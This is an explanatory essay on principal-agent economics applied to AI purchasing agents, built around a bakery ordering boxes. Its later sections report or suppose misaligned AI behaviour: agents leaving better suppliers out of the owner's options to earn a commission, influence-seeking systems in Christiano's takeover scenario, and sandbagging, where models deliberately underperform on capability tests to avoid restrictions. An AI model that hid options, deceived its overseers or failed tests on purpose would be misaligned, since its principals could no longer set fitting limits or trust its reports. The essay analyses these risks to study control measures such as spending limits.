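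How far this applies to an AI agent depends on the task. When an agent trades in a market where prices change every second, nobody has time to investigate. But the bakery's boxes are due in December, and an agent that finds a supplier in an hour instead of three weeks gives the owner more time to check. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an agent whose favourite project differs from the principal's might hold back his proposal until she has little time to examine it. If an AI agent can search the market in an hour, the owner should therefore be suspicious of a recommendation that arrives the night before the deadline.

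Having several superiors has mixed effects. If four partners own the bakery, each gets only a quarter of the benefit of checking and may leave the work to the others. But four people can notice more than one person can. If each had an *E* of 0.2 without effort and could not raise it, the chance that at least one would find the answer would be 59%. Superiors who disagree may each want to investigate for themselves, or they may give the agent a chance to play them off against each other.

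An AI agent's superiors, its developer, deployer and user, do not have equal power over it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, call relationships between people and AI systems "layered" because the provider shapes how the person and the system interact. The provider makes its choices before the user arrives, and she cannot overrule them.

### Why giving up control can pay

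Aghion and Tirole see benefits as well as drawbacks for a principal who loses control. A human agent works for the chance to carry out the project he likes, so he has less reason to investigate if the principal will probably overrule him. In the model, his return on a little more effort is (1 − *E*)*b*, where *E* is the probability that the principal becomes informed and *b* is what his favourite project is worth to him. He therefore does less as she learns more.

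Suppose the expert's effort costs are such that *e* always equals 1 − *E*. If the owner's chance of knowing falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the expert's rises from 0.4 to 0.8. With α at 0.9, her payoff rises from 0.74*B* to 0.78*B*, and she spends less effort on learning. With α at 0.3, her payoff falls from 0.65*B* to 0.39*B*. A principal with a trustworthy expert may therefore do better to leave him alone.

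However, the expert has to believe that his employer will leave him alone. An employer who promises not to read reports may change her mind when an interesting one arrives. Her promise is more believable if she has more subordinates than she can supervise. Aghion and Tirole show that, in their model, a firm should always hire past the point at which one more employee would pay for himself if nobody changed their behaviour, because the overload makes everyone else work harder. She could also give the expert an irrevocable right to decide, which would encourage him further but leave her with less control.

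This reasoning applies poorly to an AI agent. A human buyer whose boss rejects his proposals may stop looking for new suppliers, but an AI agent that has been overruled fifty times can search as thoroughly the next time. Earp and colleagues list immunity to fatigue among the ways AI systems differ from people. If *e* stays at 0.95 whatever the owner does, she gains at any α below 1 by raising her own chance of knowing from 0.05 to 0.2. With α at 0.3, her payoff rises from 0.32*B* to 0.43*B*, before subtracting the effort of learning. She still has to decide whether learning more is worth her time, but she no longer has to worry that it will discourage the agent.

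The company behind the agent could still respond as the human expert does. It pays for the computing, so if customers reject most of the proposals from a long search, it may sell them a shorter search. Developers could also train an agent on which proposals people approve, and the agent might then learn to leave out good suppliers that its users tend to reject. The agent's initiative would then depend on supervision again, but because of the company's decisions rather than any loss of motivation in the agent.

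A second reason for giving up control carries over more easily. Suppose the agent has early information that would make the principal's investigation easier. If she has the right to decide, helping her makes it more likely that she will overrule him. Let β be the fraction of *b* that he gets when her favourite project goes ahead. Aghion and Tirole show that he gains by helping her only if β is greater than *e*. An agent with a 50% chance of knowing the answer would help if β were above 0.5, but one with a 95% chance would help only if it were above 0.95, because he has less need for her to know anything. In the basic model, an agent with the irrevocable right to decide always gains by helping her, since she can only add to what he knows.

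The bakery's AI agent may not make this calculation, but the company that designed it might. The company earns a commission from Crane and nothing extra from Bell, so β is zero and the company benefits if the owner never hears of Bell. Weber's officials kept secrets for a similar reason. The owner could offer to let the agent order without her approval, but this would help only if the company then had some use for what she knew.

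The owner can also try to raise α by bringing the subordinate's preferences closer to the principal's. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment, training, career prospects and rules as ways to do this. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) says that much of this ordinarily happens through professional training and conversation, in which a manager can ask whether a subordinate sees why something matters and correct him if he doesn't. It argues that with an AI agent, people must state these reasons explicitly in advance, in a form the agent can follow and the principal can later inspect.

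### Choosing what the principal sees

So far the owner has either known everything or approved what she was given. She could also choose carefully from a list that someone else has drawn up. Suppose the agent shows her Crane, Ashworth and a third firm that delivers late. She reads all three quotes, phones two of the firms and chooses Crane. Although she examined the options herself, the agent had largely made the decision by leaving out Bell.

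Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off. Companies use such systems to sort incoming cases, suggest actions and summarise long documents, and each use affects what a manager gets to consider. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, argue that in research, too, whoever controls which hypotheses and evidence a scientist sees can shape the decision without any right to approve it.

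This extends Aghion and Tirole's argument. In their model, the agent can also choose which projects to tell the principal about, but the principal learns about either every project or none. A principal who learns a great deal about three options and nothing about a fourth falls between these cases, and may feel better informed than she is. Counting how often she rejects the agent's first choice would then overstate her control.

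Aghion and Tirole suggest other ways to detect real authority, such as looking at who benefits from decisions and whom people in the organisation try to please. In the bakery's case, Crane pays its commission to the company that runs the agent and offers the owner nothing. Crane evidently thinks the company has more influence over the order than the owner does.

Park also tested how far users can change what an AI system recommends. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that fitted the values developers train into their models and another that served a commercial aim. In one, contamination in a food factory was below the legal limit but rising, and the company could either keep producing and monitor the contamination or stop and find the source. He put each dilemma to four language models 50 times in neutral terms and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as a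 warning that the company was close to bankruptcy.

Park counted how often pressure turned a majority for the first option into a majority for the second. This happened in 67% of cases with Llama 3.1 before Meta trained it to follow instructions and values, and in 9% afterwards. It happened in 25% of cases with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 2% with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In a separate test, both versions of Llama ranked the interests at stake in eight company decisions. The earlier version put shareholders first 69% of the time, while the later one did so 28% of the time and more often favoured customers.

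The two versions of Llama shared the same underlying model, so comparing them provides good evidence that training causes much of this rigidity. The results for the commercial models are harder to interpret. The pressure on them consisted of short, general statements, and more specific reasons might have changed more recommendations. Few people would want a model to abandon food safety because the company was short of money, and a manager could always choose the other option without the model's support. Still, the tests show that someone who relies on a model's recommendations also relies on preferences that its developer chose and that she may be unable to change.

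The information may therefore be in the program while the power belongs to someone else. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which draws on Weber, argues that using AI agents leaves a gap between formal authority and actual control, and that the people who design and configure the agents now benefit from that gap. The company behind the bakery's agent may never have heard of Bell either, but it can determine who gets the order by writing a rule that ranks suppliers partly by commission.

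### The reply from formal authority

Someone who thinks power is the right to decide can accept Aghion and Tirole's equations and still reject this conclusion. In their model, the principal approves the agent's proposals because doing so serves her, and she is free to refuse. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) go further in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, arguing that formal authority exists only at the top because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, and that subordinates decide things under an informal understanding that lasts only while both sides find it worth keeping. On this account, an AI agent that decides 90% of the time does so under its owner's policy of letting it decide.

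The bakery example partly supports this reply. The principal in the model gets nothing if she refuses, but the bakery owner can always order from Ashworth, which is worth $400 to her. If α is 0.3, the agent's proposals are worth only $300 on average. She would get $430 on average by ignoring them and ordering from Ashworth whenever she doesn't know the market herself, compared with about $340 if she approved them. The agent would then have no real authority, even though it knew the market 95% of the time and she knew it only 5%. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that rubber-stamping depends on the principal having no better option. They add that if some projects would harm her and the agent can prove which ones, she can withhold approval until the agent has ruled those out.

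However, this right protects her only against results worse than her alternative. If the agent's proposals are worth more than $400 on average, she approves them, and the agent determines whether she gets $700 from Crane or $1,000 from Bell. She also has to know roughly what α is. If she believes it is 0.9 when it is 0.3, she will approve the same proposals with the same confidence, and she will not learn from a good order from Crane that Bell offered a better one. The model assumes an answer to the empirical question of whether people in this position do more than approve.

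Her protection also depends on things unrelated to what the agent knows. If Ashworth closes, the owner has no other supplier she trusts. An agent with an α of 0.3 then regains its real authority, because even a poor proposal is better than having no boxes in December.

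## The view that power is measured by the value the principal gets

On a third view, power is measured by results, so an agent's knowledge counts as the principal's to the extent that it benefits her. The bakery owner gained about $80 per order when she replaced a human expert with an AI agent that shared most of her aims, although the agent then made 90% of the decisions. Someone who locates power in information would say that she had lost power.

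People who delegate often think this way. A patient usually cares more about whether the surgeon cures her than about whether she could have directed the operation. The view also lets us compare very different arrangements, such as a bonus, a spending limit and a second opinion, by how each affects what the principal gets.

This view measures the principal's power by the share of value she keeps. The share is 0% if she does no better than she would without the agent's help, and 100% if she gets all the value that help could give her. Agency rents and agency losses both lower it.

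### The price of careful work

Suppose the owner hires a freelance buyer, and on-time delivery of the boxes is worth $300 to her. The probability that they arrive on time is 0.6 if he is careless and 0.8 if he is careful, but the extra trouble of being careful costs him the equivalent of $10. She can see when the boxes arrive but not how he worked, so she can pay only for results. He has no savings, so she cannot fine him if they are late.

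If the buyer's bonus for success is *w*, he expects 0.8*w* − 10 when he takes care and 0.6*w* when he doesn't. Care raises his chance of earning the bonus by 20 percentage points but costs him the equivalent of $10 in effort, so he takes care only if 0.2*w* is at least 10, which requires a bonus of at least $50.

A careful buyer earns the $50 eight times out of ten, or $40 on average. Of this, $10 compensates him for his effort and **$30 is agency rent**. The rent equals the 0.6 × $50 he could make by being careless, because careful work has to leave him at least as well off.

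Care adds $60 to the owner's expected gain and costs the buyer $10, so it creates $50 of value. She keeps $20 of this, or 40%, and he gets the rest. If on-time delivery were worth only $150 to her, care would add just $30 to her gain, and she would not spend $40 to get it. She would settle for careless work, even though care would have created $20 of value.

Now suppose the owner can check on the buyer. If he is careless, she catches him half the time and withholds his bonus, so carelessness earns the bonus only 30% of the time. He takes care if 0.8*w* − 10 is at least 0.3*w*, so a bonus of $20 is enough. His average pay falls to $16 and his rent to $6. The owner saves $24, which is the most she would pay for this monitoring. If it costs her $10, she keeps $34 of the $50, or 68%.

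The first increases in monitoring save the most. A 10% chance of catching him would reduce his average pay from $40 to about $31, while raising the chance from 50% to 100% would reduce it only from $16 to $10.

### Why competition may not remove the rent

Another buyer could not win the job by offering to do it for less. Suppose a rival offers to work for a bonus of $30. He would make $14 on average by being careful and $18 by being careless, so he would be careless. The owner knows this, so she turns him down.

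This makes an agency rent different from a monopoly rent, which a seller earns because customers have nowhere else to go. The owner in this example has every bargaining advantage, since she sets the terms and the buyer can only accept or refuse them. She still pays the $50 bonus because a smaller one would not get careful work from anyone with the same costs and no savings.

Competition could remove the rent if the buyers had money to risk. They would bid for the job until one of them paid her $30 in advance for the chance to earn the bonus. She could get the same result by paying $20 for success and charging $30 for failure. The buyer would still take care, because he would still get $50 more for success than for failure, but his average pay would be only $10. Whether a model contains a rent therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can pay a deposit or a fine.

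Competition helps even among buyers without savings if it brings in someone who finds careful work easier. If care cost a rival only $5, a $25 bonus would be enough, and the rent would fall to $15.

### What could take the place of a wage

The company that runs an AI agent collects the fee and has money to lose, so it could back the agent's work with a refund. Competition between providers could then remove much of the rent.

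Applying the calculation to the program itself requires something to replace the wage. This could be computing time, if the program behaves as though it wants more of it. The rent would be any computing time the program received beyond what the task needed, which it could use for other purposes. The economist Robin Hanson has used agency theory to question whether more capable AI agents would take much larger rents. The answer matters more if agents can save their rents for later.

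The numerical rewards that developers use in training are another candidate. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) points out that increasing such a reward need not cost any money and that the reward has no size limit. A developer could offer fifty points for success or fifty million, and could also take points away for failure. The buyer's rent arose because the owner could not fine him and had to pay his bonus in real money, and neither constraint applies to points.

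However, a reward can depend only on what someone can measure. In Bergemann and colleagues' framework, a designer who can measure both the agent's action and the relevant circumstances exactly can get the ideal result, while one who can measure neither gains nothing from rewards. Even if points are free, the bakery can't use them to find out whether its agent compared thirty firms or two. And because reward functions have gaps, a model trained on points for on-time delivery may not pursue on-time delivery.

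### Deciding without the agent

When the owner cannot align an agent's interests with hers by paying it, she can still choose how much authority to give it. Suppose she has chosen a supplier but doesn't know how many boxes she will need, and any number from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely. Her AI agent has studied her sales and knows the exact number. But the company behind the agent earns a commission on every box, and the agent always prefers to order 2,000 more than she needs. She knows the size of this bias, though in practice an owner would rarely know it so precisely.

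*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares ways of settling disputes using economists' standard model of this situation. The right choice, θ, lies between 0 and 1. If the actual choice is *y*, the principal loses (*y* − θ)² and the agent loses (*y* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is the agent's bias, here 0.2. Because the principal's error is squared, doubling it quadruples her loss. We multiply the owner's losses by $12,000 to express them in money, so an order that is wrong by 1,000 boxes costs her $120 and one that is wrong by 2,000 costs $480.

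If the owner ignores the agent, her best order is 5,000 boxes, the middle of the range. Her error is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5,000 boxes, or from 0 to 0.5 in the model's units. The average square of a number spread evenly between 0 and *h* is *h*²/3, so her expected loss is 0.5²/3, or 0.083. This equals $1,000, the most she could save by using the agent's knowledge.

### Taking advice

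The owner could ask the agent how many boxes she needs and decide for herself. But if she believed its answer, an agent that knew she needed 4,000 would say 6,000. If she subtracted 2,000 from whatever it told her, it would say 8,000. The lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare economics course gives the example of a presidential adviser who favours military intervention but, without telling the president this, says that the conflict is very serious.

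Some information can still get through. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the better-informed party will in effect reveal only which of several intervals the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.2, there can be at most two intervals, "low" and "high".

The boundary between them, *t*, has to be a point where the agent doesn't mind which word it uses. Otherwise it would misreport numbers close to the boundary. When the owner hears "low", she orders the middle of the lower interval, *t*/2. When she hears "high", she orders the middle of the upper one, (1 + *t*)/2. At the boundary the agent would like an order of *t* + 0.2, and it is indifferent only if this is halfway between her two orders:

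***t* + 0.2 = *t*/2 + 1/4**, which gives ***t* = 0.1**.

"Low" therefore means fewer than 1,000 boxes, and the owner orders 500. "High" means 1,000 to 10,000, and she orders 5,500. The agent is truthful because "high" covers such a wide range. If it knows she needs 700 boxes, it prefers an order of 2,700. That is 2,200 away from 500 but 2,800 away from 5,500, so the agent does better to say "low".

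A third interval would not fit. Each interval has to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 8,000 boxes here, so three would span far more than 10,000.

The rule for averaging squares also gives her loss from advice. Within an interval of length *L*, the average squared distance from the middle is *L*²/12, and the right number falls in that interval with probability *L*. Multiplying the two and adding the results for both intervals gives an expected loss of (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 = 0.061, or $730. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works out the case where the bias is 0.1. The boundary then rises to 0.3, which divides the range more evenly, and the loss falls to 0.031.

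With a bias of 0.2, the agent's advice saves the owner at most $270 of the possible $1,000, or 27%. It may save her nothing, because the agent might say the same thing whatever it knew and she might ignore it. Neither could then do better by changing their behaviour alone. Once the bias reaches 0.25, no useful advice is possible.

A neutral mediator can reduce the principal's loss somewhat. In Goltsman and colleagues' model, the mediator hears the agent's report and recommends an order, which the principal is free to reject. The best mediator deliberately adds random errors. Blume and colleagues explain that errors can help because a principal who knows that a low report may be a mistake orders a little more than it suggests. That is closer to what the agent wants, so the agent is willing to reveal more. But Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can reduce the principal's loss below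 *b*(1 − *b*)/3. For the bakery this is 0.053, or $640, so she could keep at most 36%.

### Letting the agent decide

If the owner lets the agent place the order itself, it buys 2,000 boxes too many every time. Her loss is 0.2², or 0.040, which is $480. She keeps 52%, almost twice what she got by asking for advice and deciding herself.

The bias does less damage when the agent decides, because all of its knowledge still goes into the order. An agent that orders 3,000 boxes when the principal needs 1,000 and 9,000 when she needs 7,000 is responding to her needs. When the agent only advises, both sides know that she will try to correct for the bias, and most of the knowledge never reaches her.

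Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal does better to delegate than to rely on communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. If the owner already knew she needed between 4,000 and 6,000 boxes, ordering 5,000 herself would cost her $40 on average, while delegating to the agent would still cost her $480.

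The owner keeps 27% of the value when she has the right to decide and 52% when she doesn't, which is hard to reconcile with the view that power lies in that right. She also can't keep the right and promise not to use it. If the agent proposed 7,000 boxes, she would realise that she needed 5,000 and reduce the order, and an agent that expected this would propose more. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

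### Letting the agent decide up to a limit

The owner can do better still by setting a limit in advance. Suppose she lets the agent order any number up to 8,000 and sets up her payment system to accept any order within that limit.

- If she needs fewer than 6,000 boxes, which happens 60% of the time, the agent orders 2,000 too many as before. This contributes 0.6 × 0.04, or 0.024, to her expected loss.
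- If she needs more than 6,000, the agent would like to exceed the limit but has to stop at 8,000. The right number is then somewhere between 6,000 and 10,000, and 8,000 is in the middle. Her average loss in these cases is 0.4²/12, or 0.0133, and they happen 40% of the time, so they contribute about 0.005.

Her total loss is 0.029, or $352, and she keeps 65%. A lower limit would prevent more of the agent's excess but would leave her short of boxes more often. Her loss would rise to $380 with a limit of 7,000 and to $372 with a limit of 9,000.

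Goltsman and colleagues prove that, for any bias up to 0.5, the best limit is 1 − *b*. No other binding rule does better, even one that picks some orders at random. Bergemann and colleagues derive the same limit in a model of AI agents, where it could represent a restriction on the agent's spending, tools or authorisations.

To set this limit, the owner needs to know the range of boxes she might need and the agent's bias, and she has to be able to stop a larger order. She doesn't need to know the exact number of boxes. The right to set the limit is worth $128 to her even though she has learned nothing, which is evidence against the view that all the power belongs to the party with the information.

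| | Owner's loss | In dollars | Share of value kept | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner decides alone | 0.083 | $1,000 | 0% | 0.123 |
| Owner takes advice | 0.061 | $730 | 27% | 0.101 |
| Best possible mediator | 0.053 | $640 | 36% | 0.093 |
| Agent decides freely | 0.040 | $480 | 52% | 0 |
| Agent decides up to 8,000 | 0.029 | $352 | 65% | 0.021 |

The last column measures how far the order is from the one the agent would have liked. When the owner takes advice, she misses 73% of the value, but the agent doesn't get it. The agent is also worse off than if it made the decision itself, because much of its knowledge goes unused. A low share for the principal is therefore poor evidence that the agent has power over her. Moving from advice to a limit of 8,000 boxes makes both better off.

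### Advice in the laboratory

These figures come from a model in which the agent says whatever will get it the order it prefers. If the agent told the owner the right number despite preferring a larger order, she could keep 100% just by asking. People are often more honest than the agent in this model.

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) tested how people choose between advice and delegation. In the laboratory experiment, a manager and a worker faced three possible projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, one project paid the manager 120 and the worker 10, another paid the reverse, and a compromise paid them 80 each. The manager could keep the decision and receive a message from the worker, or delegate it and decide which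 projects the worker could choose from. The experimenters varied how likely the fourth situation was.

According to the theory, a manager who delegates should rule out the worker's favourite project once the chance of conflict exceeds 30%, and should leave the worker no choice at all once it exceeds about 48%. Managers who delegated did impose tighter restrictions as conflict became more likely. But managers often made the decision themselves and relied on workers' advice, and this advice was more informative than the simpler versions of the theory predict. Workers nearly always told the truth when their interests agreed with the manager's, and distorted it mainly when those interests conflicted.

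Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few managers who take messages at face value can make it worthwhile for even self-interested workers to send informative messages. They do not conclude that most workers were honest or that most managers were naive.

The experiment doesn't overturn Dessein's result, because it involved a different kind of conflict. The bakery's agent always wants more boxes, whereas these workers usually wanted what their managers wanted, and Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that advice can beat delegation in such cases. The experiment does suggest that 27% may be too low for human advisers. The value of an AI agent's advice depends partly on whether its developer has trained it to report honestly when that leads to a smaller commission.

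### Value without control

Suppose the bias is zero. The agent always orders exactly the right number of boxes, so the owner keeps all of the value. On the third view, the agent's whole capacity therefore belongs to her.

Two different agents could achieve this. One finds out what the owner wants and orders accordingly. The other follows a fixed rule that its developer derived from the records of similar bakeries, and the rule happens to suit her perfectly.

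Then she starts supplying a market stall and needs 2,000 more boxes than before, regardless of her other sales. She tells the agent. The first agent adds 2,000 to each order, and she still keeps 100%. The second agent ignores her message and orders as before, so every order is 2,000 boxes (0.2) too small and she loses 0.04. Without the agent she would order 7,000 and lose 0.083, so her share has fallen to 52%. The second agent has not changed, and it would also have ignored her when she was keeping 100%.

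The owner's share can also rise by accident. If the agent that always ordered 2,000 boxes too many now happens to order exactly the number she needs, her share rises from 52% to 100%, even though the agent still aims to earn the commission and she has no more influence over it than before.

Getting value from an agent is therefore different from controlling it. The difference may not matter to someone who places a single order, since they get the cake even if it arrives by luck. But it matters to an owner who expects to use the agent for years and cannot be sure what she will want from it.

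A defender of the measure could reply that we should average over the things the owner might come to want. Suppose she is equally likely to need 2,000 fewer boxes than before, the same number or 2,000 more. With the fixed-rule agent, she would lose 0.04 in two of these three cases, or about 0.027 on average, so she would keep 68%, compared with 100% with the agent that listens. This version of the measure distinguishes the two agents, but it depends on how an agent would respond to instructions that nobody has given it, which the owner cannot read from her accounts.

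She would learn less from changing an instruction here than with the recycled cardboard, because she doesn't know how many boxes she needs. If she asks for 2,000 extra and the agent orders 6,000, it may have planned to order 4,000 and added her 2,000, or it may have ignored her and ordered the 6,000 it had already planned. She would have to watch the average over many orders to find out.

In the meantime, once she knows that the agent is ordering too little, she can partly protect herself by requiring it to buy at least 4,000 boxes. This minimum works like the limit of 8,000 in reverse and raises her share from 52% to 65%. She could get that much even from an agent that ignored her, provided that she noticed the problem and could enforce the minimum. She had received the other 35% only because the agent's rule happened to match her needs.

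## Whether losses grow as the agent's advantage grows

Suppose the company behind the bakery's agent replaces its language model every few months. Each new model searches more of the market and handles larger orders, while the owner's knowledge of cardboard stays the same. She loses power with every upgrade if power lies in information, but she may gain it if power lies in the value she gets, depending on how fast her losses grow compared with her gains.

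### Christiano's fear and Hanson's reply

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described one way the losses could grow. In the first half of his argument, he expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. A machine-learning system can try a huge number of ways to raise people's reported satisfaction with their lives and keep whichever ones work, but nobody can use trial and error like this to help people live good lives, because no score shows whether it worked. In his scenario, police forces would reduce complaints partly by suppressing them. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers misled them about what their money was achieving. People would correct such failures for a while, but eventually the corrections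 would become too complicated for human reasoning.

The second half is about systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence for its own ends would perform well in order to gain it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that it would by default. They would be useful and seem harmless until people depended on so many automated systems that society could not recover if many failed at once. The influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate. He also thought that people really would get richer for a while, and that there might never be a moment when everyone agreed something had gone wrong.

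Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this fear did not fit what economists knew about agents. He found it easy to believe that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity, so that people who do twice as much with an agent's help get about twice as much value, lose about twice as much to agency failures and pay about twice as much in rents. He read Christiano as claiming that the losses would outgrow the gains until people were worse off than before, and he knew of no research that supported this.

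Hanson listed conditions that researchers have found to make agency harder, including hidden information and actions, noisy results, impatience, risk aversion, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate with each other. Greater intelligence is not on the list. Economists' models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, which in effect makes them infinitely smart, yet the rents in these models are usually modest.

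Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. He suspected that the child would be better off with more capable ministers, or with a more capable pool of candidates to choose from, and thought it far from obvious that the child would be worse off.

The example shows that an agent's ability alone need not harm the principal, but Hanson's claim holds only if everything else stays equal. Several conditions on his list could change as AI agents improve. An agent that reads a thousand catalogues has more hidden information than one that reads ten. Purchasing agents might coordinate more easily if most of them ran on the same few language models. The bakery owner also differs from the young monarch, who will grow up and learn to question the ministers, because her agent is improving faster than she is.

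### What the economic models leave out

Before answering Hanson in 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether his story required enormous rents. Christiano thought it didn't, since AI agents might collect rents of an ordinary size, and the main harm would come later, from how the agents used those rents.

Economists' measure of rent does not capture this later harm. Suppose purchasing agents collect a $100 commission on one order from each of 10,000 bakeries. No owner loses more than a few hundred dollars, but the commissions add up to $1 million. Whoever holds it could buy Crane, then Ashworth, and raise the price of boxes for everyone. Hanson mentioned a similar possibility, that AI systems might save their earnings and come to control most capital, but he took Christiano to be worried about something else. Someone could therefore accept that each task will go reasonably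 well and still share Christiano's fear of losing influence over the future.

Carlier and Davidson also doubted that existing models could show that losses would stay modest. They searched extensively and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that designs contracts to exploit its customers' mistakes. Hanson's infinitely smart agents usually work for principals who are just as smart and lack only particular facts. A bakery owner as smart as her agent would know what to do as soon as she heard about Bell.

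Small changes to a model's assumptions can also change its conclusions. For example, the freelance buyer's $30 rent disappeared once buyers had money to put down as a deposit. Carlier and Davidson therefore expected no general answer to how large AI agents' rents will be.

Most models also assume that someone will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson thought enforcement was plausible while AI agents are about as capable as people, or if other AI systems help with it. Otherwise, they argued, people would soon realise that their agreements were worthless and stop using AI agents. That would require people to notice the problem while they could still manage without the agents. Research on limits such as the bakery's 8,000 boxes doesn't address enforcement, because it assumes the limit will hold.

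The principal may also not realise that the agent could take a certain action, a problem called unawareness. In the usual model, the principal cannot see what the agent did but knows everything it could have done. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. It develops a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. On a smaller scale, the bakery's agent might get a discount by committing the owner to one supplier for five years, a commitment she never thought to forbid.

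Suppose an upgrade brings the owner an extra $300 per order but also gives the agent some chance of finding an unforeseen action that would cost her $50,000. At a 0.5% chance, the expected cost is $250 and she gains from the upgrade, but at 1% it is $500 and she loses. That chance has to come from outside the model. Carlier and Davidson therefore expected little from models of unawareness, since the conclusions would follow almost directly from the modeller's assumptions.

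Hanson objected that he had only said people who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied should have to argue for it. He had not claimed that economics provided strong evidence against Christiano's scenario. He added that theories in every field can be criticized for resting on unproven assumptions. Real employers, he said, are often unaware of what their employees might do, and if models that ignored this explained real agency problems badly, economists would have every reason to improve them. He concluded that critics should either show that unawareness of what AI agents might do is different in kind or scale, or build the better models themselves. He didn't mind if such models reached obvious conclusions, since supply and demand is also a simple model and a very useful one.

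These are good replies to the general complaint about assumptions, but they are less convincing about unawareness. Employers have had a long time to learn what a dishonest bookkeeper can do, whereas each new AI model may be able to do things no earlier one could. Carlier and Davidson granted that such a departure from past experience counts against the more extreme scenarios, but thought it would follow fairly naturally if a large gap in intelligence opened suddenly.

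### The range and the bias

The model of biased orders can make the disagreement between Hanson and Christiano exact. Let *L* be the range of what the agent knows and the owner doesn't. When she might need any number of boxes from 0 to 10,000, *L* is 1. An owner who ignores the agent loses *L*²/12 on average, while an agent that decides freely costs her *b*². The share of value she keeps is therefore

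**1 − 12(*b*/*L*)²**,

which depends only on the size of the bias relative to the range.

Suppose the bakery expands and might now need anything up to 20,000 boxes, so *L* is 2. The agent still knows the exact number.

| Range of possible needs | Agent's bias | Loss if the owner decides alone | Loss if the agent decides | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 boxes | 2,000 | $1,000 | $480 | 52% |
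| 20,000 boxes | 2,000 | $4,000 | $480 | 88% |
| 20,000 boxes | 4,000 | $4,000 | $1,920 | 52% |
| 20,000 boxes | 6,000 | $4,000 | $4,320 | −8% |

Hanson's expectation matches the row where the bias doubles along with the range. The owner's loss from the agent's bias quadruples, but so does the amount she saves by using the agent, from $520 to $2,080. The fear he attributed to Christiano matches the last row, where the bias has tripled and she would do better without the agent, as she would whenever the bias exceeds about 29% of the range.

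Even then, she can avoid ending up worse off by setting a limit. With a bias of 6,000, the best limit is 14,000 boxes, which lets her keep 35% of the value. If she believed the bias was still 2,000, she would set the limit at 18,000 and keep 24%. A limit gives some protection even when she misjudges the bias, as long as the agent can't get round it and can harm her only by ordering the wrong number of boxes.

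The range can also widen without benefiting the owner. Suppose the bakery stays the same size, but she stops following her own sales because the agent handles them so well. She could once narrow the number of boxes she needed to a range of 10,000, and now she can only narrow it to a range of 20,000. The agent orders as before and still costs her $480, yet her share of the value rises from 52% to 88%. It rises only because she would now do much worse alone, so a growing share may be a sign of growing dependence.

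Uncertainty about the agent's bias also adds to the expected loss. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, when an agent decides freely, the principal's expected loss is the square of the average bias plus its variance. If the bakery's agent is equally likely to order 1,000 or 3,000 boxes too many, the expected loss is $600, compared with $480 if it is certain to order 2,000 too many. A more capable agent that people understand less well can therefore cost them more even if its average bias is no larger.

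### Tests that an agent can fail on purpose

The owner could test each new agent before deciding how much to let it do. AI companies follow a similar policy when they require stronger safeguards for models that reach certain levels of capability. But an agent might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues studied the case where a capable agent can pretend to be weak but a weak agent cannot pretend to be capable. They found that what testing can achieve depends on whether the agent's bias rises or falls with capability.

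In one version, there are two possible kinds of agent. A basic agent can handle orders of up to 8,000 boxes, and an advanced one can handle up to 10,000. The owner might need any number up to 10,000. She knows how biased each kind is, but not which kind she has.

Suppose the advanced agent wants 1,000 boxes too many and the basic agent wants 3,000 too many. The owner's best limits are then 9,000 for the advanced agent and 7,000 for the basic one. The advanced agent has no reason to fail the test, because it would get a tighter limit. The basic agent would like the looser limit but cannot pass. The owner therefore does as well as if she had known which agent she had. The test tells her which agent is more biased, even though it measures only ability.

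If the biases are swapped, the advanced agent should have a limit of 7,000 boxes, and the basic one could have 8,000. The test is then useless, because an advanced agent can get the looser limit by deliberately failing it. The owner does best to set one limit for both, about 7,760 boxes if the two agents are equally likely. In this example, being unable to rely on the test costs her only about $15 per order on average, because the two ideal limits are close together. She would lose more if capable agents needed much tighter limits than weak ones.

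Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that language models already behave this way. When testers told some models that a high score would lead to restrictions, the models deliberately underperformed. The researchers also consider the case where moderately capable agents are the most biased. In that case, the best policy sets the same limit for a range of middling agents and gives more freedom to those that prove highly capable.

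All these policies require the designer to know how bias changes with capability, which Hanson and Christiano disagree about. The designer cannot settle this with a test score, because the right response to a high score depends on that relationship.

### Estate agents and taxi drivers

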